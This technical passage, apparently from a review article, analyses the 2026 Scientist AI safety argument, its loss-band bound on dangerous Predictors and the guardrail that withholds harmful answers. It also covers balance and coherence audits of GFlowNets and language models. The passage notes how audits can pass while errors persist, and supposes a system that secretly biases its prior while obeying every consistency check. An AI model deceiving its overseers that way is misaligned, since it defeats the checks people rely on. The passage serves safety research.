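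Bengio and colleagues say that removing such epistemic inconsistencies drives training. The idea resembles a balance loss, which also compares two ways of computing the same quantity. But the answers can again agree and still be wrong. A Predictor that gives x3 a probability of 0.001 would compute an average of 0.021, which nearly matches an immediate answer of 0.02.

Fornasiere and colleagues explain why only the component that estimates probabilities has to be neutral. If the component that generates ideas produces a misleading argument, the estimator can recognize that the argument is weak. However, the estimator cannot evaluate a good hypothesis that the generator never produces.

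### Requirements in place of a loss function

The 2026 paper specifies no balance loss and does not present its design as a GFlowNet. It mentions GFlowNets only when citing two earlier works. A footnote cites the 2022 study of causal graphs by Deleu and colleagues as an early implementation of training toward the posterior. A 2024 paper that fine-tuned language models with a GFlowNet objective is one of the precedents given for the Explainer.

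In place of a loss function, Bengio and colleagues state a requirement. The training objective J must be zero when Q equals the posterior P_n on every query in a fixed family, and positive otherwise:

J(P_n) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every Q ≠ P_n

The 2026 design treats J as a divergence that measures how far the Predictor is from the posterior, but it does not specify how to compute J. This is a large gap, because nobody knows the posterior in advance. For theories, a trajectory-balance loss avoids the problem by using the prior times the likelihood, which is easy to compute, and learning the normalizing constant Z. An objective for the 2026 design would need a comparable score for arbitrary statements in natural language, many of which have no score that a program can look up.

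The requirement also assumes that the posterior has a value for every query in the family. The paper notes that this value is uniquely defined when the context has positive probability given the data. The designers therefore have to exclude queries with zero-probability contexts or fix their answers by convention.

A later requirement is that J be a weighted average of losses on individual queries, with weights given by a training-query distribution π. The queries that a guardrail uses to judge harm must have a total weight of at least τ_s.

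This distribution has the same role as a GFlowNet's training sampler. If π gives a query no weight and its answer does not enter the loss on any other query, the Predictor can answer it in any way and J can still be zero. That would violate the first requirement, so in such cases π needs full support. Full support does not ensure adequate coverage, and neither does the minimum weight, because it applies to the safety queries as a group. With τ_s = 0.1 and a million safety queries, the average weight is one in ten million, and the query about the valve could have far less.

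The accuracy argument uses a different distribution, the queries the system will meet after deployment. Bengio and colleagues assume that with enough training, the Predictor's answers come close to the posterior on all but a vanishing share of these queries. From this they prove that unjustified confidence becomes rare. At level 0.1, for example, an answer is unjustifiably confident if the Predictor gives a probability below 0.05 when the correct one is above 0.1, or makes the corresponding mistake near 1. The result still allows an answer of 0.02 where 0.57 is correct, as long as such queries are rare enough, and they acknowledge that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare queries.

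The table separates what the paper proves from what it requires, assumes or argues informally.

| Statement | Status in the paper |
|---|---|
| The posterior is the only minimum of the objective | Requirement |
| Safety queries have a minimum total weight | Requirement |
| Training never rewards the effects of deployed answers | Requirement |
| The Predictor converges to the posterior on deployment queries | Assumption |
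| Training does not greatly raise the share of dangerous Predictors at a given loss | Requirement |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss | Informal argument |
| The loss-band bound | Theorem, given the requirement on training |

### Training without feedback from consequences

The requirement that training never reward the effects of deployed answers serves part of the purpose that uniqueness served in 2025. It rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also rules out choosing between saved versions of the Predictor by how accurate their forecasts were after release, because a forecast can become accurate by changing the world. The Predictor may still learn to predict the effects of its own answers.

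Bengio and colleagues express this mathematically as a symmetry. If we relabel possible futures without changing the past or the prior, training should treat a Predictor and its relabelled counterpart the same way, because a preference for one of the two futures would break the symmetry.

In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the Predictor's published forecast influences which way it moves. If the Predictor has the symmetry, the probability it gives to a move up from 3 must equal the probability it gives to a move down from −3. It therefore can't steer the number toward 5 from every starting point, since that would mean pushing upward from both 3 and −3. It could still steer the number toward 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on which symmetries exist. A partly trained Predictor will also break these symmetries by accident, so the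 requirement applies to the training process and not to each Predictor it produces.

### The loss-band bound

The 2025 argument is mainly about the exact optimum, which real training does not reach. Bengio and colleagues (2026) ask whether training might produce a dangerous Predictor as it approaches that optimum.

The Scientist AI proposals begin with a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates the probability of a harmful event H with and without the release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by a threshold α or more. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a recipe for a deadly toxin that has a 55 per cent chance of working. If the system estimates that releasing this figure has a 30 per cent chance of causing harm, it gives no prediction. If the risk without an answer were 1 per cent, the log-odds would rise by 3.75.

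A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it with this guardrail still raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe compared with never answering. The paper measures this increase under the posterior, because nobody knows the true probabilities.

The theorem groups Predictors into loss bands, which are narrow ranges of J. It uses two quantities:

- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, among networks with random starting values.
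- **C_bad** is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band.

At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof first bounds the share of dangerous Predictors within each band. This share is at most C_bad times its initial value, which is at most R_shell, so it cannot exceed C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average of these shares over the bands, so it has the same limit. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C_bad is a billion, the limit is 1, which holds for any probability.

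Safety at low loss therefore depends on how common dangerous Predictors are among those with the same loss. The loss alone cannot determine this, because the same small average can come from minor errors on every path or from one huge error on a path that the sampler rarely draws, as in the faulty network described earlier. The 2026 argument is that harmful networks are extremely rare.

### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

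The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users severely, it might have to misjudge 100 critical replies for each of them, always in the dangerous direction. If each mistake occurred independently in 1 per cent of Predictors, only a fraction 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of Predictors would make all 10,000. Bengio and colleagues call this an illustration and say that the theorem does not assume independence.

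An appendix replaces the illustration with a geometric argument, which treats a Predictor's deviation from the posterior as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension per query. A Predictor is dangerous only if an unusually large share of its deviation lies in the few dimensions that matter for the harm. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, 100 of them matter, and danger requires at least 10 per cent of the squared deviation to lie in those 100. For a random direction, the average share is 1 per cent, and the appendix's formula limits the chance of reaching 10 per cent to about 10⁻³¹⁴.

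The full bound for a loss band is exp(K + K_μ + log N − dΨ). The term dΨ measures the geometric rarity and is about 722 in this example. The other terms count against it:

- K measures how well the signals available to training, such as gradients, happen to identify dangerous Predictors.
- K_μ measures how far the random starting values favour dangerous Predictors.
- N is the number of different patterns of error that could cause the harm.

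The geometry protects strongly against errors that point in random directions, but errors in a neural network often have a common cause. A Predictor that has missed x3 underestimates the danger in every question whose answer depends on x3. If all 10,000 judgments about the chatbot depended on one theory of how people become vulnerable, missing that theory could cause every mistake. The relevant probability would then be the chance of missing it, which could be 1 in 100.

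Bengio and colleagues recognize the general problem, writing that the rarity can collapse if the harmful errors line up with directions in which the Predictor can vary widely without leaving its loss band. A region that π rarely samples creates such directions, because large errors there hardly change J. In the geometric example, if typical Predictors already had 10 per cent of their squared deviation in the harmful dimensions, the formula would give no protection.

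Poor coverage could also make C_bad large. On-policy GFlowNet training can cause a network that samples every object to drop a mode, even with no reward for any consequence. The 2026 paper does not propose on-policy training, so this example does not predict how its design would behave. The example does show that training can lead to a harmful kind of error without a harmful signal. If one in a million random networks in a band neglected x3, and training raised this to one in ten, C_bad would have to be at least 100,000.

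Neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar loss. This search could refute the claim that such Predictors are rare by finding many of them, but it could not confirm the claim. The low-loss bands are especially hard to study because random starting values almost never produce an accurate Predictor. The design also rules out starting from an existing language model, which would change the distribution of starting values that R_shell depends on.

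### Errors outside the argument

The safety argument covers harm that requires many coordinated errors or very large ones. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If one wrong answer about a valve is enough to destroy an industrial plant, the rarity of coordinated errors offers no protection.

A missing theory falls between the two cases. The definition of a dangerous Predictor depends only on the harm it would cause, so a Predictor whose missing theory causes enough harm counts as dangerous even if it has no goal. But the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare was designed for errors that have to be arranged one by one.

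The theorem does not cover errors in the posterior itself. If the dataset contains too little information about a hazard, a perfect Predictor will underestimate it, and so will the measure of danger, because it uses the same posterior. The theorem also assumes that nobody has designed the prior or selected the data to cause harm. It excludes deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, and interactions between several Predictors.

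Small permitted risks can also add up. With a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail would release 100 answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.09. If the increases added together, the total would be 9, enough to raise a one-in-a-million risk to about 0.8 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a separate condition that the whole series of answers stays within A_safe when the Predictor is perfect, and they say that designers must check or assume it for each deployment. Under this condition, an appendix gives a simpler result for readers who doubt the limit on C_bad. Like the 2025 proposal, this result relies on convergence, because the deployment approaches the safety of the ideal guardrail as the Predictor approaches the posterior.

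### Objections and replies in the 2026 paper

Bengio and colleagues argue that an approximate system can be trusted when exact Bayesian inference is intractable, because approximation does not create a reward for steering the world and its errors show up as a higher loss or greater uncertainty. The claim about rewards is convincing if training meets the requirement on consequences. The claim about errors holds only for errors on queries that training samples often enough, as the faulty GFlowNet showed.

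Another objection is that training might produce an inner optimizer, a process within the network that pursues its own goal even though the reward did not specify one. The reply is again that such a process would have to sustain a rare pattern of errors. A further objection is that any capable system will seek power, because power helps with almost every goal, including accurate prediction. The reply is that training never rewards the Predictor for making the world easier to predict. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and outcomes observed after deployment can enter only a later training run, as ordinary records.

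Self-fulfilling forecasts posed a problem for the 2025 uniqueness argument, because several forecasts may each come true if published. Suppose that announcing a 90 per cent chance of a bank run would raise the chance to 90 per cent, while announcing 5 per cent would keep it at 5 per cent. The 2026 design queries the Predictor separately for each possible announcement, and each query has one correct answer. Code outside the Predictor then chooses between the two forecasts by explicit, auditable rules. The Predictor must still estimate accurately what would follow from announcements that nobody has made, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. The 2026 paper suggests adding small artificial cases of self-fulfilling prediction to the training data.

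Critics might also object that the network could know more than it reports, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues answer that the Explainer must state its reasons in ordinary language and the Predictor checks each one, so a hidden plan would either appear in the explanations or make them less consistent. They accept that this solves only part of the problem, since some internal representations may be impossible to put into words.

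The authors also consider whether a system that only predicts could compete with agents that run experiments and use tools. They would let outside code search databases or run programs and pass the results to the Predictor as evidence. They leave the safety of full agents built this way to future work.

Much of the case still needs experimental testing. LawZero says that the assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing. The 2026 paper suggests tests such as checking whether the Predictor gives the same probability to a statement and its paraphrase or translation, and comparing its answers about whether a claim is true with its answers about whether someone made the claim.

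## Testing a trained network for balance and coherence

Anyone who has a trained GFlowNet and its reward function can compute the balance residual on any path. This takes little compute because it requires running the network only once per state and evaluating the reward once per path. The errors that can be detected this way depend on where the paths come from.

### Forward and backward audits

The simplest test is to draw new paths from the trained policy. This quickly finds objects that the policy samples far too often, but it often misses objects that the policy neglects. The near-collapsed network in the example, with Ẑ = 3 and a probability of 0.001 for x3, has a 37 per cent chance of drawing 1,000 paths without reaching x3. A fully collapsed network would never reach x3, so it would pass this test regardless of how many paths were drawn.

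A backward audit starts from objects that the policy did not supply:

1. The auditor collects finished objects from other sources, such as laboratory records, a long MCMC run or a separately trained network.
2. For each object, the program draws several paths by backward sampling and computes their residuals.
3. The auditor examines the largest residuals and their signs, since an average can hide one severe error.

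The table compares the near-collapsed network with the earlier Z = 100 solution, which gives x3 a probability of 0.97.

| | Near-collapsed network | Network with Z = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual on the three paths to x1 and x2 | −0.001 | 0 |
| Residual on the path to x3 | −7.4 | +3.0 |
| Chance that 100 forward paths include x3 | 10% | almost 100% |
| Total variation distance from the posterior | 0.62 | 0.35 |

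Both networks pass on the first three paths and fail on the fourth. A forward audit would detect the second network's failure immediately, but only a backward path from x3 reliably detects the first network's failure.

Known objects also provide a check on the estimated normalizing constant, because the true constant cannot be smaller than the sum of their rewards. Once x3 is on the list, the known rewards add up to 8, so the estimate Ẑ = 3 is too low. An estimate of 100 is harder to refute, because undiscovered objects might account for the other 92.

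Lei and colleagues report results that look like this kind of collapse. They trained networks on a four-dimensional grid with 32 positions per side and 16 equal high-reward regions. Networks trained with trajectory balance and those trained with flow matching both ended with an L1 distance of 1.875, with no visible spread across five runs. The L1 distance is twice the total variation distance, so a network that sampled only one of the 16 regions would score 2 × 15/16 = 1.875. Lei and colleagues also note that these networks rarely sampled paths from different regions, which reduced the spikes in their training loss.

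A backward path from a missing region would expose such a collapse, but running this test requires knowing where the region is. The reward formula shows this on the grid, while finding the region is the hard part in a search over molecules or theories.

An object can have the correct probability even when its path residuals are large. Suppose a policy samples the posterior exactly but builds x2 through a nine times out of ten, while the audit uses a uniform backward policy. With Ẑ = 8, the residuals on the two paths to x2 are +0.59 and −1.61, although x2 has the correct probability of 0.25. To test the object's probability directly, the program can average the ratio P_F(τ) / P_B(τ | x) over backward paths. The ratios on the two paths are 0.45 and 0.05, which average to 0.25.

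### Consistency within subsets of objects

Comparing these object probabilities with the target distribution would still require the true Z. In their study of flow imbalance, da Silva and colleagues avoid this by comparing objects only within small subsets. Their metric, flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS), removes Z by rescaling the probabilities and the rewards within each subset of β objects, as in the within-batch comparison described earlier. FCS is the total variation distance between the rescaled probabilities and rewards, averaged over many subsets. If an object's probability cannot be computed exactly, it is estimated by averaging over backward paths.

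With β = 2, the example has three possible pairs. For the near-collapsed network, the distance is 0 for x1 and x2, 0.83 for x1 and x3, and 0.71 for x2 and x3, an average of 0.51. For the network with Z = 100, the average is 0.14. These averages differ from the full total variation distances, but da Silva and colleagues prove that FCS is zero exactly when the network samples correctly. The proof assumes that β is at least 2 and that every subset of size β has a positive chance of selection.

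In practice, the subsets come from batches of objects drawn by a fixed policy. If that policy were the near-collapsed network, only 12 per cent of batches of 128 would include x3, and the measured error would average about 0.075, compared with a true distance of 0.62. A uniform policy would include x3 in nearly every batch, but it would not help find one exceptional string among 2¹²⁰.

A second theorem bounds the gap between FCS and the total variation distance, but the bound grows with the number of objects divided by β. With a million objects and subsets of 128, it guarantees a gap below 0.1 only if the network's total probability for every such subset is within about 0.00003 of the correct value. An auditor cannot check every subset, so the evidence for FCS is mainly experimental. The rank correlation between FCS and the true distance was 0.99 for building sets and 0.90 for sequences,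 and FCS was up to a thousand times faster to compute. Both tasks were small enough for an exact comparison, and da Silva and colleagues did not test FCS on molecules or language.

They also used FCS to test the scores that researchers usually report. One of these divides the mean reward of the network's samples by the correct mean and caps the result at 1. In the example, the correct mean is (1² + 2² + 5²)/8 = 3.75. The near-collapsed network has a mean reward of 1.67 and scores 0.45, while the network with Z = 100 has a mean of 4.90 and gets a perfect score of 1.

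The same thing happened with two GFlowNet variants that add guidance at intermediate steps. Da Silva and colleagues trained them without forcing the flow into each finished object to equal its reward, so even zero loss did not guarantee correct sampling. Both variants scored 100 per cent on building sets and bags, while ordinary trajectory balance scored 94 and 81 per cent, even though it was closer to the target by FCS. The variants also found more high-reward objects, another common measure of success.

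Shen and colleagues criticize correlation scores on held-out objects because the correlation can be perfect even when the network's probabilities rise too slowly or too steeply with reward. In their small biochemical tasks, they instead compare the distribution of rewards among the network's samples with the correct one. They acknowledge that this compares only rewards. A network that never sampled one hypothesis, but sampled another with the same reward twice as often as it should, would still pass.

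### Total-variation monitoring

Lei and colleagues turn a set of residuals into an upper limit on the total variation distance. The test uses two samples:

1. The program draws m objects from the target distribution and follows the backward policy from each to the start.
2. It draws n paths from the forward policy.
3. It checks that no residual in either sample is larger than c in size.

If the network passes, then with confidence 1 − 2α,

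total variation distance ≤ e^(2c) − 1 + log(1/α)/m + log(1/α)/n

The first term, e^(2c) − 1, covers errors on paths with residuals of at most c. The other two terms allow for paths with larger residuals that the samples missed. If such paths had a total target probability of p, the chance of missing all of them in m draws would be at most e^(−pm), so p is unlikely to be large if none appear in the sample. With c = 0.05 and 1,000 sampled paths of each kind, the distance is at most 0.11 with 95 per cent confidence. The formula does not depend on the number of states.

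The near-collapsed network would almost certainly fail, because five draws from the target distribution miss x3 less than 1 per cent of the time. But drawing from the target distribution is the problem the GFlowNet was meant to solve. Lei and colleagues can draw from it directly for trees and grids with known rewards. For larger problems, they use a buffer of the highest-reward objects found so far, and the guarantee then covers only the relative probabilities within the buffer.

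If the buffer contained only x1 and x2, the near-collapsed network would pass with a limit of 0.009, although its true distance is 0.62. Lei and colleagues say that the result extends approximately to the whole space if the buffer holds nearly all the reward and Ẑ matches the buffer's total. The near-collapsed network meets the second condition because Ẑ and the buffer's total are both 3. The auditor cannot verify the first condition without knowing how much reward is missing from the buffer.

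A single bad path can also make the limit useless, because c has to cover the largest residual. Lei and colleagues therefore add the same positive amount, called a reference flow, to both sides of a path's balance condition. This shrinks the residual to c, and a second formula accounts for the additions:

total variation distance ≤ (1 − e^(−2c)) · (1 + Δ/Z)

Δ is the total reference flow over all paths. Suppose that paths that together have 1 per cent of the target probability have residuals of −3, and all other residuals are within 0.05. The reference flow allows c to be 0.05 instead of 3, which lowers the limit from 0.998 to 0.11. The program estimates Δ/Z from backward paths, so this method also needs samples from the target distribution.

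The Stable GFlowNets method trains on the adjusted residuals, recomputes a limit of this kind during training, and stops when the limit falls below a chosen value. But the stated confidence applies to a single test, and repeated testing gives a network several chances to pass by luck.

In the experiments, the estimated upper limit stayed slightly above the true distance on a tree with equal rewards. On the grids, it followed the measured error but was looser on the harder grid. The largest task was generating RNA sequences of 14 letters, with about 268 million possibilities and a buffer of 10,000. On this task, a direct comparison using 100,000 samples stopped improving, while the limits still showed progress with only 1,000 samples.

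The distances measured in direct comparisons level off partly because of sampling noise. On the 32-position grid, Stable GFlowNets reached an L1 distance of 0.663, and the next best method 0.674. By our calculation from the reward formula, even a perfect sampler would score about 0.62, because the 100,000 test samples are spread over some 65,000 high-reward cells. The small difference between the two methods is therefore weak evidence about their accuracy.

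### Coherence across queries

Comparing a network's answers to different queries can reveal an error without samples from the target distribution. In the earlier example with two observations, suppose the network gives the correct posterior after the first observation but answers 0.333, 0.666 and 0.001 after the second, giving x3 almost no probability. Updating its first answer with the second observation gives 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8, so the two answers conflict. If the network had also given x3 a probability of 0.001 after the first observation, the updated probability would be 0.002 and the answers would nearly agree.

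Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, applied a related test to seven language models. The single-author preprint tests the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X | z), over all states z of a hidden variable

The same law implies that the Scientist AI Predictor's direct answers should agree with its averaged answers. Potash assumes that the seven models were not trained for this consistency, but does not test this assumption.

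One item is about whether a textile plant will close, given reports from three sources and their track records. The hidden variable is whether one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is the weighted average, 0.307. The network gives each probability in a separate call so that one answer doesn't influence another.

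The residual is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the weighted average. A model that gave the correct component probabilities but answered 0.35 directly would have a residual of about 0.2. Other items involve fault diagnosis, tables of counts and multi-step claims about invented people and companies. Some prompts give every probability as a number, while others use words such as "usually".

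Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts, which included some questions in three wordings. Potash used these to separate variation between wordings from inconsistency that persists across all three. The table gives residuals in log-odds. An asterisk marks a persistent part whose 95 per cent interval excludes zero.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent part | Correlation of residual with error |
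|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08* | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27* | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28* | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35* | 0.40 |

GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual for different reasons. GLM's answers vary mainly with the wording of the question, so averaging its answers across several wordings would reduce its residual. Gemini's inconsistency remains when the wording changes. The estimates of this persistent inconsistency use only 83 cases per model, so their intervals are wide. Three models also ran at a different reasoning setting from the rest, although Potash found no evidence that longer reasoning on the same question improved coherence.

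Residuals were near zero when the synthetic prompts stated every number. They were largest for multi-step claims described in words, at 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

Larger residuals went with larger errors in every model. Potash notes that this is partly mechanical, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. One question was about the chance that a battery would perform well if a slow charging method were imposed on every battery. DeepSeek answered 0.67, the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Its component answers implied the correct value, 0.605.

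The residual does not show which answer to trust. Across all cases, the weighted average was closer to the truth than the direct answer only 39 to 49 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Even when a model's residual was small (at most 0.1), its direct answers were wrong by 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds on average, partly because words such as "usually" have no exact numerical value.

### How to read a passed check

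A small residual on the kinds of paths or queries used in training shows that the optimization worked on them. If training did not enforce the constraint, a small residual is evidence of generalization. Potash's results are evidence of generalization if, as assumed, the models were not trained to satisfy the constraint.

Training a network on the same identity used to test it would change what the test measures. When two answers have partly separate sources of error, disagreement between them is a warning that at least one is wrong. A penalty on disagreement can remove that warning without correcting the error. If the direct answer is 0.20, which is wrong, and the weighted average is 0.57, which is correct, training can close the gap either by raising the direct answer or by lowering the average. Developers who train for consistency therefore have a reason to reserve some identities for testing.

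Neither kind of pass shows that the answers are accurate. In the earlier valve example, a system that had nearly lost x3 gave a direct answer of 0.02 and a weighted average of 0.021. Its residual was only −0.04, smaller in magnitude than any model's mean in Potash's study, but its direct answer was wrong by 4.2 log-odds. Detecting this error requires comparing the system's answers with something other than each other, such as the reward of x3, an exact posterior on a smaller problem or recorded outcomes.

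Passing the balance and coherence tests also does not show that a system has no goals. A system could secretly lower the prior probability of x3, answer every question from the altered posterior, and still obey all the rules of probability. An accident of training could produce the same answers, and therefore the same residuals.
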